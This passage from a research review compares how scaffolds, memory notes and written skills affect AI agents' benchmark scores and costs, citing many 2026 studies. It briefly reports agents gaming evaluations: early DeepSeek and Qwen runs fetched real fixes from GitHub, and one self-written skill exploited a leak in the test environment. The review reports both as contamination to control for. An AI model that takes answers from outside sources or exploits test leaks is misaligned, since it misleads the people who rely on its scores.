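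Both readings can therefore be right, depending on the decision. A team choosing among the strongest models might gain as much from testing scaffolds as from testing models. But replacing a strong model with a much weaker one means making up tens of points, and scores from these scaffolds rarely differ by that much.

When two models have similar average scores, the scaffold can change which one scores higher. In ShellBench, the open model Hy4 averaged 49.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 54.7%. Hy4 reached 54.8% in its best scaffold, Pi, which was higher than GPT-6.2 Sol's score in three of the five scaffolds. When each model used its best scaffold, GPT-6.2 Sol led by 4.2 points.

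ShellBench also varied how much each model was asked to think. Going from the lowest to the highest setting raised the score by a median of 9.9 points, slightly more than the typical gap between the best and worst scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points, compared with a gap of 6 points between its scaffolds. Extra thinking uses more tokens but needs no new software or search.

### Comparing a swap with a rerun

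Language models don't behave identically every time, so two runs of the same agent can give different scores. A change in score after a scaffold swap is hard to interpret without knowing how large this run-to-run difference is. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured it by rerunning agents on the same tasks without changing the model, the scaffold or anything else.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, specialised tools for reading and editing files, and automatic shortening of the history. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command-line tool and never shortens the history. They took the tasks from SWE-bench Verified and divided them into the 45 hardest, based on human estimates of the time needed, and 447 others. They cut off internet access after finding that 71% of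 early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub.

The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved. Several numbers in one cell are a run and its reruns.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43) and 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21 and 23 |
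| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |

No scaffold was consistently the best. At the median, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, or about six. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. When a scaffold was the only one to solve a task in the first run, it usually wasn't the only one to solve it in the second. A model also edited about the same files after a scaffold swap as it did after a rerun.

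The larger set of tasks allows tighter limits on the difference between scaffolds. Four models ran on it, giving 12 comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model. In eight of these, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent have very different designs, but their average scores across the four models differed by only 0.2 points.

A single run can be misleading. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode scored 3.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. With both runs combined, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

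Scaffolds may still matter on the hard tasks, because with only 45 of them, a test would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Two larger effects did stand out, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, its solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two scaffolds, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

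Liu and Han traced much of the first effect to a small design difference in how the scaffolds handle cut-off responses. Every provider limits the length of a single response, and Qwen3.8-27B often hit the limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although the difference could be chance. A scaffold evolver that read these trajectories might well find the same defect, and fixing it would help this model much more than it would help a model that writes short responses.

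The first and last rows are the most relevant to substitution. Qwen3.6-35B solved between 10 and 15 of the hard tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. Even if the scaffold caused the whole 5-task difference between Qwen's worst and best runs, that would be only 19% of the 26-task gap between the two models' lowest scores. When two models are closer in strength, their ranking can change with the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 and 23 tasks in Claude Code, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. That difference is small enough to be noise, and the newer model was slightly ahead when both used Claude Code.

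### What the same model costs in different scaffolds

Scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can have very different running costs. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

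The cost of a run depends on the instructions and tool descriptions the scaffold sends to the model at every step, the history it has kept and sends with them, and the number of steps the model takes. The instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104 and its history grew with every step.

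How much money a smaller model saves depends on the scaffold it runs in, and a scaffold's cost with one model is a poor predictor of its cost with another. On the same hard tasks, the cheapest scaffold for GLM-5.3-Flash was the most expensive for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Measurement errors can distort comparisons between scaffolds. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared model vendors' own scaffolds with deepagents, which works with models from several vendors. The first version of the study, in August, reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi withdrew those figures after finding that the software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Some of the Anthropic spending still has no matching usage records, so the true ratio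 for Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold was responsible for that spending.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Arjmandi's study also measured accuracy, using tasks that were private or newer than the models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. On 80 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the study could have missed a difference of several points. The interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 in favour of Anthropic's scaffold.

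With Anthropic's scaffold, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower than with deepagents on 61 tasks taken from working code repositories, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these differences almost cancel out, which is why the overall scores are nearly tied. Arjmandi chose to divide the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds, teams should choose a scaffold based on their mix of work rather than on a single average.

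How well a model works with a scaffold can depend on mundane details such as the format of commands. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software upgrades, ran models in both Terminus 2 and another scaffold, OpenHands. Terminus 2 has the model put several commands into one structured response, while OpenHands takes one action at a time, with clearly named fields. Most models did better in OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 7.9 points, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus did better in Terminus 2, by 2.6 and 4.3 points. Similarly, all five OpenAI models in ShellBench got their lowest score in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes.

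Scaffolds can also differ little in score because the model already solves nearly every task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a benchmark of long coding tasks and ran three open models in three scaffolds each. Scores differed between scaffolds by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. Dan and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affects cost more than accuracy. But Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so a difference of 1.7 points is large relative to the 2.5% it left unsolved.

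### Where the scaffold made a large difference

Some scaffold effects are far larger than any of these, and most have identifiable causes. The largest comes from how a scaffold is connected to a benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose assistants on 350 real bug reports in eight programming languages. One was OpenClaw, a popular open scaffold for personal assistants, running on GLM 5.1. With a minimal adapter, which passed the task to the model and left it to write out its patch as text, the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a full adapter, which let the model edit the files directly and then extracted the changes automatically, it solved 71.2%. An earlier version of the study reported 19.1% and 73.4%.

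The share of patches that could not be applied to the code fell from 69.1% with the minimal adapter to less than 1.5% with the full adapter, but the model had not become any better at fixing bugs. The patch format requires exact line numbers and surrounding text, so a single mistake makes the whole patch unusable. A study that improves a scaffold like the minimal adapter could report a gain of 50 points for fixing a formatting problem.

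Zheng and colleagues then gave seven scaffolds equally complete adapters and ran each with three models, three times. Large differences remained. These are the shares of tasks solved in four of the seven:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 38.5 | 62.9 | 71.5 |
| GenericAgent, evolved | 45.1 | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| OpenClaw | 60.9 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
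| Hermes Agent | 62.8 | 73.1 | 81.7 |

Here one scaffold, Hermes Agent, did lead with every model. Switching Qwen 3.6-flash from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent, another existing scaffold, closed almost 100% of its gap to GLM 5.1 in GenericAgent (62.8% against 62.9%) without any learning. The better scaffold helped the weaker model more, but GLM 5.1 still led by 10.3 points when both models used Hermes Agent, down from 24.4 when both used GenericAgent.

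The second row of the table shows the only evolved scaffold. Zheng and colleagues used the Meta-Harness method to revise GenericAgent's code, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the evolver. All three models improved, but the evolution used the same tasks as the final test, which favours the evolved version. Qwen 3.6-flash gained 6.6 points from the evolved scaffold and would have gained 24.3 from switching to Hermes Agent. A team with a poor scaffold would probably spend its money better by trying a few others before evolving its own.

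GenericAgent is cheaper to run, though. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running all 350 tasks cost $12 in GenericAgent, $36 in Hermes Agent and $99 in ZeroClaw, a scaffold that solved fewer tasks than Hermes Agent.

Running out of space in the context window is another cause of large effects. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two ways of handling the history. The plain version kept the full history in the prompt and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The managed version started trimming once the prompt filled half the window, keeping the four newest tool results whole and cutting older ones down to their beginnings and ends. It also warned the model when it kept repeating a failing command. It did all this with fixed rules and no extra model calls.

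| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Managing the history raised the number of solved tasks by two-thirds in the smallest context window but made no difference in the largest, where the agent almost never ran out of space. The same rules also helped three other models in the smallest window. One of them, Devstral, solved 53 tasks with the rules and 22 without them.

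In the smallest window, the managed version solved 72 tasks and the plain version solved 43. The same model solved 102 with a large window and no management, so the scaffold made up for about half of the loss from the small window. The managed version also read about twice as many tokens as the plain version, 80.7 million against 37.8 million, mainly because it kept working after the plain version had stopped. Lewis ran each version only once per task.

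Time limits can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. Giving each task a larger budget closed the gap, so the model could do the work in Terminus 2 but needed more time. Arjmandi saw signs of the same problem. Of 81 attempts that hit the 20-minute limit, 22 had already produced a correct patch.

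A scaffold can also lower a strong model's score. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested models on reasoning tasks over very long inputs, with and without a scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B solved none of them by itself and 38.5% in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60% by itself, 40.5% in OpenCode and 68% in mini-SWE-agent. Comparing the two models only in OpenCode would be misleading, because they would look almost equal even though GPT-5.6 Sol does better with no scaffold at all. The fairest test gives each model the scaffold that suits it best, and GPT-5.6 Sol then leads by 29.5 points.

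### Scaffolds that start every task afresh

Apart from the evolved version of GenericAgent, the scaffolds in these swaps are general-purpose software, mostly with no accumulated memory of similar tasks. Some can build up such a memory, including Hermes Agent, which can save notes and skills between sessions. But Zheng and colleagues' system sets up an agent for each task and clears its state afterwards, so Hermes Agent probably kept nothing from earlier tasks.

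Studies of existing scaffolds can't show how much a better one might add. If every scaffold on a leaderboard gives the model a command line, the command line contributes nothing to the variance in their scores, even if the agents would do badly without it. Similarly, if none of the scaffolds contains a library of lessons about the tasks, the scaffold's 8% or 14% share doesn't include the value of such a library. The matched-budget tests of evolution come closer to measuring that value, but they covered only a few kinds of task, and the evolution mostly revised prompts and code. The most direct evidence comes from agents that carry written experience from one task to the next.

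## Persistent memory: where it closed the gap and where it did not

Written notes can help an agent keep track of a long task or pass on lessons from one task to the next. The first use produced the most striking match between a small model and a frontier one. *AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) brought the scores of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, close to those of Claude Opus 4.5 on three games without changing Qwen's weights.

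### How AutoMem keeps notes

The games come from BALROG, a game benchmark for language models. Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements, such as making stone tools, and is scored by the share the agent reaches. MiniHack is a set of eight short mazes, puzzles and fights, scored by the share completed. NetHack is a dungeon game that can last 100,000 turns, scored by how deep the agent gets and how much experience it gains. Each game generates a new world from a number called a seed, so an agent can't memorise the map.

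The AutoMem agent has a folder of text files that the model can read, search, create and add to. At every step, the model first decides whether to record what just happened, then looks up whatever it needs and chooses its next move. Each episode starts with a fresh folder, so the agent carries no notes from one game to the next.

Two automatic loops improve the agent. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 reads complete records of past games and rewrites the scaffold, including the prompts, the layout of the files and the commands for using them. The agent then plays again, and the loop keeps the revision only if the average score goes up. In NetHack, for example, the agent had been adding every observation to one map file, which filled with thousands of duplicates. Opus wrote a command that keeps one entry per location and overwrites it when the agent sees the place again. This command and a few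 other changes cut the growth of the notes from 138 characters per step to 6.

The second loop changes the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.7 picks out good memory decisions from the agent's own games and uses them to train a copy of the model. This copy handles the notes, while the original model still chooses the moves.

| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, recent history only | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
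| Qwen2.5-32B, file memory before revision | 25.0 | 7.5 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, revised scaffold | 47.3 | 27.5 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, revised scaffold and trained memory model | 51.4 | 30.0 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 40.0 | 6.8 |

The third row shows the result for a fixed model. With the unrevised file memory as the baseline, the first loop closed 91% of the gap to Opus 4.5 on Crafter, all of it on MiniHack and 73% on NetHack. It closed 69%, 62% and 18% of the gap to Gemini 3 Pro, respectively. The training in the second loop added little by comparison. Its 2.5-point gain on MiniHack equals one more success in 40 attempts.

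Until Opus revised the scaffold, the folder of files added only about 5 points each on Crafter and MiniHack, which is within the margin of error. The model scored 10.0 on MiniHack without any files when it was asked to reason step by step.

### What the match leaves out

The scores for the last three models come from the benchmark's leaderboard, where they played in the default scaffold, without the revisions. Wu and colleagues conclude that well-managed memory matters more than model size on these tasks, because their 32B agent beat Qwen2.5-72B by a wide margin. But the 72B model might have gained just as much from the revised scaffold. When both models used the default scaffold, the larger one scored higher on Crafter, 27.3 to 19.6.

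The small model also had help from Opus 4.6, the successor to the large model that the agent nearly matched. Opus 4.6 wrote the revisions and put a good deal of game knowledge into the scaffold. Its first revision for Crafter filled a file with the rules for survival and for making each item. Later ones listed what the agent could make from its current supplies, suggested what to gather next, and blocked impossible moves and attempts to sleep beside a monster. In MiniHack, the scaffold included an instruction to head for the stairs once they came into view.

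Some of these changes concern memory, but others supply knowledge, do part of the planning or check moves. Wu and colleagues attribute their result to optimising memory alone, meaning they left the game-playing model's weights unchanged. The scores reflect all the revisions together, so they don't show how much the notes contributed.

The evaluation also had no held-out worlds. The first loop accepted or rejected each revision by its score on a fixed list of seeds, and the reported scores come from those same seeds. The samples are small, with 10 episodes for Crafter, 40 for MiniHack and 5 for NetHack.

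Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain on Crafter, which is nearly four times its standard error. The gains on MiniHack and NetHack are a little over twice their standard errors, which is less convincing because the search kept only the best performers. Although the system tied with Opus 4.5 on MiniHack, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true difference could easily be 10 points or more.

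AutoMem is still good evidence for the weakest kind of substitution. For a known game, a team could use a frontier model to write a scaffold, then run a much smaller model with it and score about as well as the frontier model does without it. Each game needed its own scaffold, so the team would have to pay for a new one for the next game.

### When the agent has to keep its own records

Much of a NetHack dungeon is out of view at any moment, so an agent without a map wanders in circles. With the revised scaffolds, the share of steps the agent spent stuck or pacing back and forth fell by 32% to 65% across the three games. Notes should help most on tasks like this, which depend on what the agent saw earlier but can't see now.

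In an extreme example, *Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) had agents work out a battery's internal properties, such as electrode thickness, from its charge and discharge curves. The agent proposes values, a simulator predicts the resulting curves, and the agent compares them with the target curves and tries again. Its memory records what it changed in each round and what happened. The researchers tested several versions on eight cases, with 15 rounds per case.

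| Model and memory | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with memory | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with memory | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with memory | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B without memory | 32.9% |

The 14B model with memory did far better than the 32B model without it, so memory helped more here than doubling the model's size. But the 7B model, which had the full record of its attempts, couldn't make good use of it and did about as badly as the 32B model without memory. The task needed both memory and a model above some minimum strength.

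Removing the memory is also a drastic change, because the agent then searches by trial and error without knowing what it has already tried. Ordinary optimisation software uses the results of its earlier trials, and one such program reached a 1.0% error on one of these battery problems without a language model. The averages may depend on one or two bad cases. In the main experiments, which used a stronger model, the error on the same type of battery averaged 12.6%, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points.

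Most agents keep some record of the past, so a more practical question is whether a better record helps. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a framework for swapping one part of an agent at a time. Its main test was DeliveryBench, where the agent works as a courier in a simulated city, choosing orders and managing its time and energy, and is scored on profit per hour. GPT-5 mini averaged 8.5 over three runs with a basic memory that mainly returned raw observations. With the same model and reasoning method, it averaged 30.7 over three runs using MemoryBank, which also stores summaries of experience and general insights about the city.

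In the study, agents often failed because they lost track of what they had done. In one household task, an agent had to put two pillows on a sofa, but after placing the first, it mistook that pillow for the second and kept picking it up and putting it down. Memory helped less consistently on shorter grid puzzles, where there was less to keep track of.

In the same study, switching to MemoryBank with the same reasoning method raised Qwen3-4B, a very small model, from 0.0 to 2.9, while GPT-5 mini gained 22.1. The gap between the two models grew from about 9 to about 28. These figures come from separate experiments, so their exact sizes may not be comparable, but nothing suggests that the small model was catching up. Across the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the stronger ones generally still earned more when each model had its best combination of parts.

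Training helped the 4B model more than notes did. Reinforcement learning raised its profit from 0.0 to 5.6 with the basic memory. Adding MemoryBank after that training lowered profit to 4.0, perhaps because the model had learned to act on one form of input and now received another. A second version learned to summarise its own history during training, and adding MemoryBank raised its profit from 5.8 to 7.1. Some of these differences may be noise, but the results suggest that an agent may need training with notes before notes help it.

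### Lessons that come up again

AutoMem's notes disappear at the end of each game. Notes that last across tasks can help only if later tasks resemble earlier ones, and the best evidence that such notes help comes from household chores and online shopping. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents collect lessons from 200 household tasks in ALFWorld and 400 shopping tasks in WebShop. It then stopped the agents from writing new lessons and tested them on 402 new household tasks and 4,055 new shopping requests.

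This design avoids several of AutoMem's weaknesses. The test tasks were held out, the agents wrote their own lessons, and both models received the memory. The ALFWorld columns show the percentage of tasks solved, and the WebShop columns show the average score.

| Model | ALFWorld, no memory | ALFWorld, with memory | WebShop, no memory | WebShop, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3 | 87.1 | 41.8 | 65.9 |
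| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.2 | 96.3 | 46.0 | 73.5 |
| Gap | 14.9 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

The weaker model with memory beats the stronger model without it by 26 points on ALFWorld and 20 on WebShop. When both models have memory, the stronger one leads on both benchmarks.

On ALFWorld, the weaker model gained more percentage points, but the stronger one was approaching the ceiling. In log-odds, the stronger model gained more, 2.80 against 2.06. On WebShop, the stronger model also gained more percentage points. So these notes let a small model overtake a larger, newer one that had none, but they did not replace the better model's abilities. The notes that agents evolved on ARC-AGI-3 likewise raised both models' scores and widened the gap between them.

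ALFWorld is close to ideal for persistent memory because it has only six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. A few hundred attempts cover each type many times, so the agent can mostly look up the right order of steps without combining lessons in new ways.

The card game Slay the Spire 2 is less repetitive. The player builds a deck while climbing through a series of fights, and the cards, rewards and routes differ every time. Human players win about 16% of games at the easiest difficulty. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a scaffold that could include two kinds of stored experience: summaries of earlier games and skills for recurring situations such as boss fights.

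| Scaffold | Wins in 10 games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt, skills and summaries of earlier games | 6 | 82.1 |

Skills coincided with the largest improvement, but even the difference between 3 and 6 wins is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.37). If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a study would need about 42 games with each scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference is smaller, 4 wins against 6, in the comparison that isolates the skills.

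The summaries added no wins, probably because the scaffold already describes the current cards, enemies and health at every decision, so the agent has little hidden state to remember, and because a past game is a poor guide to the next one. But ten games are far too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Cheng and colleagues also gave two other models both kinds of stored experience from Gemini's games, and each model played five games with it. Qwen3.6-27B's score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither won a game, and both scored far below Gemini's 70.4 without stored experience.

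### What notes cost

A note takes effort to write, and it takes up space in every prompt that includes it. On long office and coding tasks, these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in code editing, web research and document processing. Each model attempted every task three times with a basic scaffold and three times with a scratchpad added. The model could call a tool to save a note, and the scaffold put the whole scratchpad into every later prompt.

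On tasks that would take a person half an hour or more, the scratchpad helped none of the ten models. The average loss was about 0.05 on a score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.71 to 0.58. Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but the division is not clear-cut. Of three models that each lost 0.03, they count two as hurt and one as unaffected.

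They attribute the losses to overhead. Each attempt was limited to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens, and saving a note used a step. Sending a 500-token scratchpad at every one of the 70 steps would also use 35,000 tokens, or 29% of the limit. This explanation is plausible, but every long task ran under the same limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger budget would eliminate the harm. In AutoMem, by contrast, reading and writing notes took extra calls to the model but no extra moves in the game.

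The scratchpad also could add little, because the basic agent already had the conversation history in its prompt and could reopen the files in its working folder. Some of the document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, so the agent has little to remember.

Notes make more sense when they replace the history instead of adding to it. Cheng and colleagues built AgenticSTS, a scaffold for playing Slay the Spire 2 that creates a new prompt for each decision from the current state and selected notes. The part of the prompt that changes stayed at around 5,000 tokens. They also ran two public agents that send a growing history with each decision, and in the worst run a single prompt reached about 500,000 tokens. With Gemini 3.1 Pro making the strategic decisions, each of these agents lost all five of its games, while even the minimal version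 of AgenticSTS won three of ten.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agents also differed in how they connected to the game and how many moves they made per call, and one of them often sent invalid commands. But it does show how many tokens a full history can use on a long task, and why a small set of notes can use fewer overall. Good notes can also reduce the number of steps a task takes. In WebShop, the memory used by Yin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-27B's average from 10.6 steps to 5.3.

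### Which notes to keep

A lesson that looks sensible can still have no effect or do harm, so Yin and colleagues test each lesson before saving it. After a task, the agent picks out up to five important decisions and writes a lesson from each. The system then replays each decision with and without the lesson and measures how the probabilities of the possible actions change. The lesson should make the model more likely to repeat a good decision and less likely to repeat a mistake.

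Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons that they examined in ALFWorld barely changed the probabilities. Some pushed in the wrong direction, making a good action less likely or a mistake more likely. Removing the harmful lessons mattered far more than removing the useless ones, at least for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Lessons kept | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All candidates | 73.4% |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
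| Those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |

The final version stored 41% fewer lessons than the one that kept everything. The check requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer, and a list of possible actions, which a coding agent doesn't have. It also covers only the decision that produced the lesson, so the evidence that the lessons were useful elsewhere comes from the held-out tasks.

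Other ways of organising notes gave very different results on the same tasks. Yin and colleagues compared their system with nine existing memory methods. With each of the two models, four of the nine scored lower on ALFWorld than using no memory. The worst, Mem0, solved about 12% of tasks with either model. It solved 89% of one type of task and almost none of the others, so its low score may reflect how the researchers connected it to the benchmark more than it reflects its notes.

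The results for another method, SimpleMem, are harder to dismiss. It raised Qwen3.5-27B from 61.2% to 92.5%, second only to the researchers' own system, but lowered Qwen2.5-14B from 46.3% to 32.8%. This widened the gap between the models from about 15 points to 60. A team that chose SimpleMem for its results with the larger model, then switched to the smaller one to save money, would have done better to run the smaller model without it.

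## Written skills: made by people, made by models, and found by search

The notes that agents keep in memory come from their own attempts. A skill can also come from a specialist, from a model that writes it before trying the task, or from a search that tests several versions and keeps the best. Skills from these sources give very different results on the same benchmark.

### What is in a skill file

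The required file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. At first the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads its instructions, and it opens scripts or reference files only when it needs them. This keeps a large collection of skills from filling the context window, but the agent may never read a skill with a poor description.

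Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, print a skill for exporting the parts of a 3D scene as OBJ files, a common format for 3D shapes. Shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

```
name: threejs-structure-parser
description: Exports the named parts of a Three.js scene as OBJ files.

Run scripts/export_scene.mjs on the scene file.
- Each shape belongs to the closest named group above it.
- Convert shapes to scene-wide coordinates before saving or merging.
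- Check the output against the tests before finishing.
```

The agent passed all five test attempts with this skill and failed all five with a generic one whose only instructions were to inspect its inputs and check its work.

Most skills are this simple. Li and colleagues collected about 2 million skill listings. Of the skills they could download, 60% consisted of a single file. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long.

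### What skills written by people add

For the current version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on the 87 tasks, three times with skills written by people and three times without. The task instructions never mention the skills. Before any human review, an automated check rejected skills that contained a task's filenames, special numbers or expected outputs. With the skills, the average score rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

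In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and gave the function calls to fit it. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), two fields that models probably know better from training.

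Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the skill led the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed.

Li and colleagues also conclude that small models with skills can match larger models without them. They cite the pairs in the first two rows below, and the other two rows come from the same results. All these models ran in the OpenHands scaffold.

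| Weaker model | Without skills | With skills | Stronger model | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | MiniMax M3 | 29.7 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 | 47.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 |

The weaker models match the stronger ones only when the stronger ones have no skills, and M2.7's 2.2-point lead over GLM 5.1 in that comparison is well within the margin of error of about 6 points either way for each score. M3 is also M2.7's successor, so that pair differs in generation as well as any difference in size. When both models have skills, GLM 5.1's lead over M2.7 grows from 14.6 points to 23.5, and M3's grows from 11.6 to 18.1. These stronger models also gained more in log-odds. But the gap between the two Claude models narrowed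 from 12.2 points to 6.9. GPT-5.4 Mini with skills didn't reach GPT-5.5's score without them.

These results show that the models failed because they lacked a procedure, since the same model succeeded once it could read it. But an agent may not have been able to supply that procedure itself. Somebody had to know which distribution hydrologists use, so a team that uses a written procedure instead of a stronger model has to pay for a specialist's time.

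Researchers also dispute how general the skills are. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, point to a SkillsBench task about counting flood days. Its three skills give the data service to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which comes close to a full solution. Li and colleagues' checks rule out copied answers but not skills that fit a task this closely. The benchmark's skills are also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, against 6.2 for the wider collection.

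### Skills that a model writes before trying the task

SkillsBench has a third condition, which Li and colleagues ran with three of the 18 combinations. In one session, the agent reads the task and writes skills for it using Anthropic's skill-creator guide, but is told not to solve the task. The agent then attempts the task in a new session with only those skills.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-made skills |
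|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the score by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-made skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written skills on an earlier version of the benchmark. The set of tasks has changed since then, and apparently so has the way the model writes its skills, so the larger loss doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing them.

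Li and colleagues read a dozen attempts to find out what went wrong. Some skills contained confident mistakes. In a task about calculating the mass of a scanned object, the agent stated in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and built in a conversion, so both attempts gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-made skill includes a warning against this assumption, though the benchmark later began to accept the millimetre reading as well. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, so writing the skill could use up the time for solving the task. The clearest success came from a leak, because the agent had written its skill inside the test environment and listed the exact components that needed fixing.

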